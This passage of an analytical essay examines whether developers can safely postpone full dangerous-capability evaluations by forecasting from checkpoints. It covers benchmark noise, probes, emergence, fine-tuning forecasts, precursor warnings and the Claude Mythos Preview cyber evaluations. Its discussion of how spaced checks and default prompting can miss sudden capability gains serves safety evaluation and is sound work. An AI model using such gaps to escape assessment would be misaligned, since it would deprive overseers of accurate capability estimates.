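Some of the error in any forecast comes from the benchmark score being predicted, which moves up and down from one checkpoint to the next even when the model has almost stopped improving. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. This variation alone could easily put a checkpoint on the wrong side of a cut-off.

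They define noise as the standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores divided by their mean, and signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar-sized models, also divided by the mean. The ratio of signal to noise predicted whether a benchmark would rank small models in the same order as large ones, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks. Neither measure predicted this on its own. Noisier benchmarks also tended to have larger errors in the two-step forecast.

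Averaging the scores of several neighboring checkpoints is a simple remedy. With a moving average, the order of models partway through training matched the final order more often at almost every step, but the gains were modest. When models of 60 million parameters were used to predict the order of models of 1 billion, averaging raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 68.9% to 71.3% on a combined score for 30 benchmarks.

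Switching from accuracy to bits per byte, the length-adjusted loss on the correct answer, made a much bigger difference. On one set of programming problems, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 2 to about 42. On a set of math problems, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 51%, about chance, to 90%.

The math result seems to contradict *DataDecide*, where the probability of the correct answer did not help on math, because the two studies predicted different things. Heineman and colleagues measured both the small and large models in bits per byte, whereas Magnusson and colleagues were trying to predict how many problems the large models would solve. When Magnusson and colleagues changed their target to probability, they also got more than 80% of pairs right. On math, then, a small model's probabilities predicted a large model's probabilities well, but not whether the large model could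 solve the problems. A developer who reports a smooth, low-noise forecast may have made the problem easier by changing the target.

### Probes that read the model's internal states

Another approach uses the model's internal activity instead of its output probabilities. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small separate network, to estimate whether a checkpoint's answer to a question would be correct before the checkpoint started writing it.

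To make training data for the probe, the researchers had a base-model checkpoint answer each question eight times and recorded the fraction of correct answers. They then trained the probe to predict that fraction from the checkpoint's hidden states, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes the question. In the most successful design, each layer of the probe receives the hidden states from the matching layer of the model, and the last layer outputs a single number between 0 and 1.

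The main measure of accuracy was AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher number to a random question the model usually gets right than to a random one it usually gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. On a checkpoint of the smaller Olmo 3 model from step 800,000, the probe averaged 0.79 over six benchmarks, compared with 0.58 for a prediction from the loss on each question. The probe did best on programming problems (0.92) and worst on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (0.67).

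Once trained, the probe cut the time for each evaluation from 0.78 hours to 0.05. But preparing it took 8.4 hours, mostly spent generating the answers, so it saves time overall only from about the twelfth checkpoint onward. It saves more time on models that write out long reasoning. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the probe was 232 times as fast and made up for about 115 hours of preparation after nine evaluations.

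Liu and colleagues tested old probes on new checkpoints, because a probe that needed retraining for every checkpoint would be no use. A probe trained at step 200,000 still scored 0.75 on the final base model, and one trained at step 1.4 million scored 0.78. Results were similar for the larger Olmo 3 and for Apertus, a Swiss open model. Unlike Patel and colleagues' forecast, an old probe must still be run on the new checkpoint, so it makes the next test less work but doesn't predict the result in advance.

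AUROC also measures only whether the probe ranks questions correctly, but a safety check depends on the success rates themselves. On Apertus, the earliest probe's squared error rose from 0.080 on its own checkpoint to 0.138 on the last one, where a freshly trained probe had an error of 0.109. The old probe still separated easy questions from hard ones, but its estimates of the success rates had become less accurate.

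A similar weakness appeared when researchers added random noise to a checkpoint's weights until its average score fell from 50% to 29%. The probe's estimate fell only from 52% to 46%, less than a third of the actual drop. They tested only a fall, but a probe that lagged behind a rapid gain in the same way would underestimate the checkpoints that most need a full assessment.

### Ordinary scores and elicited scores

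Premise 1 is reasonably well supported for ordinary benchmarks, provided the developer can use earlier models to choose the measure and can tolerate errors of several points. But all of these studies forecast default scores, not fully elicited ones, and mostly on multiple-choice questions, math problems and short programs.

Liu and colleagues' probe could underestimate how much repeated sampling improves a model's results. The probe estimates a success rate for each question, but its training data comes from only eight attempts per question. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in 50 would fail all eight attempts 85% of the time, and the probe would then learn to predict that the model can't solve the problem. Given 50 attempts, the same model would have a 64% chance of solving it.

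Testing how well a model predicts an expert's solution could be very useful for dangerous capabilities, since evaluators need only a written solution, not a laboratory or a working scaffold. But a model might assign low probability to an expert's steps because it would solve the problem another way. Barnett and Thiergart's condition for premise 1 was that success on the proxy task must be necessary for success on the dangerous one, and a model doesn't need to predict a particular expert's wording to succeed at the dangerous task. Averaging over several experts, as Patel and colleagues did, covers more routes but can't cover them all. A high score is therefore a better reason to start a full assessment than a low score is to skip one.

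## Sudden gains in capability between checks

A developer who forecasts later scores by extending a smooth curve will be wrong if the model's ability suddenly rises above the curve. Premise 2 is that no such gain will happen before the next check.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the standard definition of emergence, in which a model's performance on a task stays at the level of random guessing up to a certain scale and then rises well above it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists several papers that use the word more loosely, for any ability the model wasn't trained for, however quickly or slowly it appears.

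### Ability, scoring and calendar

Even under the standard definition, a sharp rise on a chart can have different causes. One is a jump in the model's underlying ability, where it goes from failing at something to doing it reliably over a short stretch of training. If that stretch falls between two checks, the earlier check may give no warning.

All-or-nothing scoring can also produce a sharp rise when the ability itself improves steadily. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model has to get every step right, and it succeeds at each one independently with probability p. It then completes the task with probability p¹⁰:

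| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% |

Between the third row and the last, success on each step rises by less than a third, but success on the whole task rises from about 3% to 35%. The effect is stronger for longer tasks. With 32 steps, raising success on each step from 90% to 97% raises success on the whole task from 3% to 38%.

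Finally, a new model may be better than the past monthly rate of progress would suggest even if nothing sudden happened during training. The developer may have used much more compute than usual, and the model may have improved steadily throughout.

A jump in underlying ability is the hardest of the three to guard against. A jump that appears because the score counts only complete success is no less dangerous, since an attacker needs the whole attack to work, but evaluators can anticipate it by measuring the steps separately. A jump relative to the calendar trend mostly affects developers who schedule their tests by date.

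### The dispute over emergence

Wei and colleagues introduced the idea of sudden gains in capability as models get larger in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Their examples included multi-step reasoning and specialized coding tasks, where small models scored no better than chance and large ones did well. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness came from the choice of metric. They showed that sharp rises in accuracy or exact-match scores often became smooth curves when the same models were measured by the probability of the correct tokens.

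Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, objected that the outcome people care about is sometimes all-or-nothing, so a smooth metric doesn't remove the practical problem. They also found that smooth metrics don't always give smooth curves. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the probability of the correct answer still rose suddenly.

Du and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size and found that scores on some tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous metrics. A developer could watch for that level during training, but can find it only from models that have already passed it, and no such models exist for a new dangerous capability.

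The debate also left open what had suddenly improved. *Large Language Models and Emergence* cites an argument that many emergent abilities are really a predictable improvement in using the examples in a prompt, together with better instruction-following after post-training. If so, some of the small models may already have had the relevant skill but failed because of how evaluators tested them.

### Jumps that vary from run to run

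Most charts of emergence show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between. As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of models that succeeded and the average score both rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore see either a smooth trend or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the random seeds.

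Zhao and colleagues checked whether the split was an effect of exact-match scoring by switching to a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. The two groups remained. The jumps were real, but they didn't happen at a fixed model size, so the results don't completely support either side of the earlier dispute.

In their language model experiment, they imitated separate training runs by randomizing the last attention layer and the output layer of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near 0% because it had failed to learn to answer with a letter. The other group scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The copies therefore differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format, so a similar jump on a check that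 requires letter answers would be poor evidence of new knowledge.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied individual training runs, which is closer to a developer's situation, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. After the first few hundred steps, Pythia has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps until step 143,000.

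In one test, the model was given a sequence of numbers and then most of the same sequence again, and had to supply the next number. The probability of the correct number stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of this jump varied widely between seeds. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did.

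Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. They copied the patterns of up to 16 attention heads (the components that compute them) from the first successful checkpoint into the failed one just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. The failed checkpoint therefore already had most of what the task required, although its output showed almost no sign of it.

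These models are tiny, the skills are very simple, and each of the main tests used a single prompt. A benchmark averages over many prompts, so jumps at different times can add up to a smooth curve. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence that any particular skill will improve gradually. This is a problem if a model lacks only one or two of the skills it needs for a dangerous task.

### Forecasting a jump by fine-tuning

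Snell and colleagues asked whether a developer could predict a jump in capability using only models that still score at chance. Their method relies on fine-tuning on the task, which makes the jump happen earlier. A checkpoint that scores at chance with a few worked examples in its prompt may do much better after training on a few thousand examples, and with more training examples the jump appears in even weaker checkpoints.

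They describe the relationship between loss and score with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, B is the score before the jump and A is the slope after it. E is the point of emergence, the loss at which the score starts to rise. A higher E means that weaker models can already do the task. The second equation, which they call an emergence law, describes how E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

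E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Fine-tune a series of checkpoints on the task, repeating this with several amounts of data, down to a few hundred examples.
2. Measure the score of every fine-tuned checkpoint.
3. Fit both equations together to all the scores, giving more weight to the runs with less data.
4. Set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, and read off the loss at which the model should succeed without fine-tuning.

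As an invented example, suppose the fit gives k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.65, using natural logarithms. The jump comes at a loss of about 2.09 with 6,400 fine-tuning examples and about 1.95 with 400. With five examples in the prompt, it should come at about 1.73. A developer whose latest checkpoint has a loss of 1.85 would see only chance-level scores from prompting, but could forecast that those scores will start to rise once the loss falls by another 0.12.

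Snell and colleagues tested the method on the OpenLLaMA models, using checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version to forecast when the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions would improve. The four benchmarks were MMLU, CommonsenseQA, the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. All four forecasts came within 0.1 nats of the true point. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.)

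They then removed the later 3-billion-parameter checkpoints to see how early the forecast would work. It worked with less training compute than the first model past the jump had used: 4.3 times less on MMLU, 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. Within a single run, that would mean a warning about a quarter of the way to the jump in the best case and about halfway in the worst.

The results are somewhat less precise than they look. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, and the figure of 3.9 is measured from the earlier success. An error of 0.1 nats can also be large in practice. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems that LLaMA 2 models almost never solved, and predicted a jump 0.15 nats beyond the largest model. They estimated that this corresponded to a model with about 325 billion parameters, compared with 70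 billion for the largest existing one. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size, so nobody can check the forecast.

No other team appears to have published a direct test of the method. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes it alongside other forecasting approaches. The later work on random seeds bears on one of the method's assumptions, that pretraining loss determines whether a model has the ability. This held well on broad benchmarks for the three model sizes Snell and colleagues tested. It is less likely to hold for narrow skills like those Baherwani and colleagues studied, which models of the same size learned at very different times. Snell and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on one task will work as well for agents, which must combine many skills.

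For a safety decision, the fine-tuning runs may be more useful than the forecast. The forecast predicts what the model will do with an ordinary prompt, but a capability threshold applies to what it can do under full elicitation, which includes fine-tuning. In the example above, the checkpoint at a loss of 1.85 scores at chance when prompted but is already past the jump when fine-tuned on 400 examples, so the developer has no reason to wait for the forecast to come true.

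### Precursors and warning time

Many safety policies rely on a simpler kind of forecast, in which the developer continues training as long as the model lacks a precursor of the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that precursors are reliable and describe three possible outcomes of this approach.

- **Warning in time.** The precursor appears, a check detects it, and the developer has time to add safeguards before the dangerous ability develops.
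- **Checks too far apart.** The precursor does come first, but both abilities develop between one check and the next. If a developer checks at 10, 20 and 40 units of compute, a precursor that appears at 12 gives no warning of a dangerous ability that appears at 18.
- **No warning at all.** The two abilities appear together. This could happen if both depend on some third factor, such as a general improvement in planning, or if a better elicitation method unlocks both at once.

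Testing more often helps in the second case but not in the third. Compute alone is also a poor measure of the gap, because a better algorithm or a new post-training method can bring the dangerous ability closer without more compute.

How much a missed warning matters depends on the risk. For misuse, a thorough assessment before release can still catch a sudden gain. Barnett and Thiergart warn that waiting until then may be too late for a misaligned model, because training it or using it inside the company could already be dangerous.

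Researchers have measured how much warning a precursor gives for one skill, copying repeated sequences. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* trained 30 small models with identical settings and recorded when each developed the attention pattern that precedes this skill. The order in which the models developed the pattern closely matched the order in which they learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977). Across 80 runs with various settings, the skill typically appeared at about 1.19 times the training step at which the pattern appeared. If the pattern appeared at step 10,000, the skill would follow at around step 11,900, and a developer who checked every 3,000 steps could easily find both at the same check.

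*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) used a different method to forecast when the same skill would appear. It fitted a constant to five Pythia models and fixed it before measuring six other models. All six forecasts were within 25%, with a median error of 5%. However, five of the six models were versions of Pythia with duplicates removed from the training data, so they were similar to the models used for the fit.

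These results show that an event can be random from one run to another and still be preceded by warning signs within each run. But researchers understand the mechanism behind copying unusually well. Nobody has identified a comparable internal precursor for writing exploits or planning an attack with a pathogen.

### Easier tasks and partial credit

The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that dangerous tasks rarely require only one skill. Most have many steps and easier versions, so evaluators can give credit for each completed step and see the score rise long before the model completes the whole task.

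A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much the choice of metric can matter. The test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The success rate for complete attacks therefore rose from zero to 30%, while the average number of steps completed rose from 16, for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, to 22. An evaluator who tracked steps would have known that earlier models could already get halfway.

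Partial credit works less well when one step is much harder than the others. Suppose a model succeeds at nine steps of a ten-step task 99% of the time and at the remaining step 2% of the time. Its average step success rate is 89%, but it completes the whole task less than 2% of the time. If success on the hard step rises to 60%, the average increases only to 95%, while the completion rate reaches 55%. The average would make this look like slow progress. Evaluators need to report each step separately and focus on the step the model fails most often.

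Checks may also fail to measure how a model does on the later steps of a task if it never reaches them. Mythos Preview at first failed AISI's second simulation, an attack on industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the equipment. AISI notes that the result therefore doesn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Starting some attempts partway through would measure the later steps better.

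Partial credit also can't make progress look gradual when the model learns a step all at once, as the Pythia models did when they learned to repeat a sequence. The reply is strongest for long tasks that require many skills of similar difficulty, and weakest for tasks where the model lacks only one skill.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case of a large gain in a dangerous capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared it with the trend since early 2025. The benchmarks mostly measure the ability to write code that exploits known flaws in programs. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It found much less evidence of a leap in finding new flaws, because companies had also begun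 to spend far more on looking for them.

Anthropic's system card, its report on testing Mythos Preview, describes a test of writing exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. In earlier work, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 72% of trials, a figure also highlighted in 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026). Almost all of the successes used the same two flaws, so the 250 trials were far from independent. The gain looks smaller when measured by the number of flaws each model could exploit, which was four for Mythos Preview and one, unreliably, for Opus 4.6.

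Whether this was a break from trend depends on which trend it is compared with. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that it wasn't one after allowing for the model's larger size and the time since earlier models. Estimates of the trend over time have also changed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks models could complete fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview exceeded both estimated trends, but it is unclear by how much because it completed the longest tasks in the set every time.

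Differences between versions of Mythos Preview are more relevant to premise 2. Epoch AI found that an early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, whereas the version that partners received in April was much stronger. AISI also tested two checkpoints. The later one completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier one, and the industrial attack in three of ten, compared with none. Either difference could be due to chance with so few attempts, but both are consistent with Epoch AI's finding. A developer who had relied on the early checkpoint's scores would have underestimated the released model. The amount of training between the checkpoints is not public, so the gain could have been sudden or steady.

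Anthropic reports seeing early indications during training that the model would have very strong general capabilities, and it was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review before allowing widespread internal use on February 24. But the review concerned whether the model might damage Anthropic's own systems, and the early indications did not specifically predict that it would be good at writing exploits. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic made no special effort to train the model to hack, so the training plan would have given little warning either.

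OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who tests Anthropic's models for misuse, was staggered by what Mythos Preview could do when he first tried it that February. His reaction is weak evidence about what the automated checks had found, since the people who ran them may have known more than he did. Anthropic says it tests multiple snapshots and considers trends during training, but its system card gives no cyber scores by training checkpoint. Anthropic also says it discovered oversights late in the evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities.

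Anthropic still treats premise 2 as uncertain. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its misalignment assessment that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. If Anthropic kept enough of Mythos Preview's checkpoints, it could find out whether exploit-writing improved steadily or jumped. It would run the Firefox test on each checkpoint, with partial credit and the same amount of elicitation.

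## Whether early scores hold after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Premise 3 is that the developer can predict how much fine-tuning and reinforcement learning will change the model's performance. If the checkpoint comes from the middle of pretraining, its performance will also change before those stages, when the developer lowers the learning rate.

### The unfinished learning-rate schedule

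While the learning rate is high, large updates keep overshooting the best nearby values for the weights. The weights settle only when the updates shrink at the end of a run. This helps explain why intermediate checkpoints in *EvoLM* did worse than finished models trained on the same number of tokens.

The size of the shortfall depended on the test. The models had 1 billion parameters, and each got one pass through 100,000 fine-tuning examples before the math test. That test used the easiest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

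| Model | Multiple choice, before fine-tuning | Math, one attempt | Math, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, finished | 46.4% | 2.8% | 17.9% |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.1% | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| 40 billion tokens, finished | 49.4% | 3.0% | 18.0% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.1% | 1.4% | 9.4% |

The checkpoints were 0.3 points behind on multiple-choice questions, which a developer might reasonably ignore. But with 16 attempts at the math problems, they solved only half to two thirds as many. A correction for the unfinished schedule that works for one kind of test can therefore be much too small for another. A developer could measure the shortfall directly by copying a checkpoint, lowering the learning rate over a short extra run, and testing the copy.

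Scores from before fine-tuning might mislead, because lowering the learning rate during training can raise them but reduce scores after fine-tuning. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, keeping the learning rate constant for some and lowering it as usual for others. The larger constant-rate model was 0.8 points behind the best model with a lowered rate before fine-tuning and 1.1 points ahead afterwards. In one set of runs with a mid-training stage, a model that kept a constant rate throughout was 2.1 points behind a model whose rate fell during mid-training, but 2.5 points ahead after fine-tuning. The tests before and after fine-tuning were different, which may explain part of the reversal.

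The two studies partly conflict. *EvoLM*'s checkpoints also had a high learning rate, but they did worse than finished models after fine-tuning. One possible reason is that Yano and colleagues searched for the best fine-tuning settings for each model, whereas *EvoLM* gave all its models the same single pass. In both studies, checkpoints with an undecayed learning rate scored low before fine-tuning, so an early check on such a checkpoint will usually underestimate the model.

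### Fine-tuning each checkpoint before the test

Instead of predicting what fine-tuning will do, a developer can fine-tune each checkpoint briefly and test the result. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model with 7 billion parameters, describes such a probe. The developers fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on the same small set of examples, then ran the same tests on each. Scores rose steeply during mid-training, when the model trained on about 600 billion tokens with more math, code, reasoning and instructions:

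| Test | End of pretraining | End of mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 35.83% | 74.12% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 43.29% | 73.78% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 29.57% | 72.64% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 44.17% | 72.63% |

The last checkpoint got three passes through the fine-tuning examples and the others got two, so some of the final rise may come from the extra pass. *ZGCM-1* acknowledges this and treats the results as diagnostic rather than as a matched experiment.

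The probe also underestimated the model. The released version, after ten passes through a much larger fine-tuning set, scored 97.1% on MATH-500, 23 points above the last probe. Reinforcement learning did not contribute to that score, but the model had learned to write out long reasoning, with up to about 258,000 tokens per answer. A developer who treated the brief fine-tuning as a stand-in for all of post-training would have expected the model to fail about a quarter of the problems, but it failed about 3%.

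Brief fine-tuning can give a lower score than no fine-tuning. When the developers tested the last five pretraining checkpoints directly, the average on a subset of MMLU was 59.5%, about 15 points higher than the score after brief fine-tuning at the end of pretraining. The drop could be due to forgetting during fine-tuning or to a difference in how the two tests presented the questions. For a safety decision, it makes sense to run both tests and use the higher score.

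### Base-model scores that rank fine-tuned models badly

This kind of probe requires a separate training run for each checkpoint, so developers would still like a measurement of the base model that predicts the result. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested several such measurements. They made 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model with different training data and objectives, fine-tuned them all on three kinds of task, and checked how well the measurements predicted which model in each of the 1,225 possible pairs would do better.

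The usual measure, perplexity, is e raised to the power of the loss, so both rank models in the same order. Perplexity picked the wrong model in 62% to 67% of pairs, which is worse than chance. This is probably partly because some versions had been trained to fill in missing stretches of text. That training can help with later fine-tuning, but ordinary perplexity measures only how well a model continues text from left to right. The training objective doesn't normally change within a single run, so perplexity may work better for comparing checkpoints than this result suggests.

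Scores on a test of answering questions from retrieved documents, with five worked examples in the prompt, correctly predicted which of two models would score higher after fine-tuning in 70% to 77% of pairs. A classifier that combined five measurements was right in 73% to 75%. The classifier's accuracy was close to chance for pairs with the most similar fine-tuned scores and about 90% for pairs that differed most, so it would help least with models close to a threshold. Zeng and colleagues tested only the final checkpoint of each version and left intermediate checkpoints to future work.

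*EvoLM* has a clearer case of the two scores moving in opposite directions within one model's training. The researchers continued training a 1-billion-parameter base model on 50 billion tokens of math text, and its scores on general multiple-choice questions fell slightly. After fine-tuning, though, it solved 19% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 6% for the model without the math training. A developer tracking only the general scores would have missed this improvement.

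### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

More pretraining can also make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

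Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining and trace it to models' growing sensitivity to changes in their weights. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of much smaller models, the damage grew with the length of pretraining. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it can destroy more of what a model has learned if the model was pretrained for longer. Eventually this extra damage outweighs the benefit of the extra pretraining.

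The public OLMo checkpoints differed in both learning rate and token count, so comparing them could not show which was responsible. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the learning rate matters more. They measured how much a model's predictions changed when they added noise to its weights. In two models trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, this sensitivity stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply. In one of them, SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning also rose sharply at that point. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and it comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

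The learning rate at the end of training can't be the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues also trained small models from scratch, lowered the rate to zero in every run, and still found that longer pretraining could make fine-tuned models worse. But the longer runs spent more updates at low learning rates, so Rofin and colleagues could still be partly right.

Overtraining is a fairly minor problem for the decision to postpone full elicitation. It makes the later model harder to improve, so it is more likely to make a forecast too high than too low. The reported losses are a few points, and Springer and colleagues found no such effect in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters at up to 3 trillion tokens. Rofin and colleagues report that fine-tuning at a lower learning rate also reduces the damage. Overtraining is more of a problem when evaluators use fine-tuning to elicit capabilities.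 The last checkpoint may not be the one that responds best to fine-tuning, so a test of the finished model could miss what someone could do with a stolen earlier copy.

### From fine-tuning scores to reinforcement learning

A good score after supervised fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a good score after reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) put hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters through both stages, varying the fine-tuning data or the number of passes through it. In one set of runs on Llama 3 8B, scores after fine-tuning accounted for only 43% of the variation in math scores after reinforcement learning.

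In some of the exceptions, fine-tuning raised scores but was followed by weaker results from reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly, probably because those solutions resembled what the model already wrote, but the resulting models gained less from reinforcement learning than models fine-tuned on a random selection. Repeating the same examples for eight passes gave higher scores after fine-tuning than two passes did, but lower final scores. With Qwen3, fine-tuning lifted scores well above the base model's, but the more fine-tuning a model had received, the lower its final score was.

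Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is the loss on fine-tuning examples held back from training, which rises when a model begins to memorize. It is useful only for comparing models that trained on similar data. The other is pass@k with a large k, here 64. To reduce the noise, they generated n = 256 answers per problem, counted the c correct ones, and estimated the chance that a random selection of k answers would include at least one of them:

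pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If two of the 256 answers are correct, the success rate on a single attempt is 0.8%, but pass@64 is 44%.

Pass@64 ranked the models much more accurately than single-attempt scores did. The table gives its rank correlation with scores after reinforcement learning.

| Model and what varied | Single attempt | Pass@64 |
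|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, amount of fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B, amount of fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, choice of examples | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B, choice of examples | 0.70 | 0.98 |

This makes sense because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem and can learn from them only if at least one is correct. Pass@k estimates how many problems meet that condition.

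The experiments covered only math and this one algorithm. Each correlation also covers only versions of a single model that went through the same reinforcement learning. To forecast a score rather than a ranking, a developer must first complete some reinforcement learning runs and fit a line to the results. That line may not hold for a new recipe, or for a model much stronger than those used to fit it.

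### The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve occasionally. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores the model's answers. If they are right, enough attempts by the base model should reveal nearly everything the trained model will be able to do.

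The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them in math, programming and questions about images. On one math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. During one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell.

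Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model had guessed its answers, which is possible with hundreds of attempts. They read its reasoning for the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and 24 of the 25 had at least one sound solution. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because code has to pass a series of tests. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check used only two problems.

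*EvoLM* offers partial support. When reinforcement learning continued beyond four passes through the data, pass@16 fell even as the proportion of correct answers kept rising. But a moderate amount of training had raised pass@16, from 47.6% to 58.4% on math for a 4-billion-parameter model. Sixteen attempts may be too few to reach the point where Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake trained ones.

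Others argue that reinforcement learning adds abilities if it goes on for long enough or uses the right problems. Kang and colleagues call the question debatable, citing ProRL, a 2025 paper that argues for prolonged training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change their result.

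Two other papers suggest that gains and losses on different problems partly cancel out in an overall pass@k score. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning, but the model also lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training only on problems the model already solved more often could lower it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly finds that reinforcement learning helps when the model's most common answer is right, but when that answer is wrong, it can suppress a correct answer that the base model gave occasionally.

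Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new capability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) says a problem is within a model's capability boundary if the model would solve it at least once in unlimited attempts, which no experiment can test directly. A model with a true success rate of 0.2% on a problem has about a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. If it does, and training then raises the rate to 10%, the capability will look new. Under the strict definition, the problem was within the boundary all along, even though in practice training took the model from almost useless to fairly useful on it. Yue and colleagues concede that even random text would contain the right solution after enough attempts, so they limit their claim to numbers of attempts that a laboratory can realistically run.

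### Pass@k as a forecast and as a ceiling

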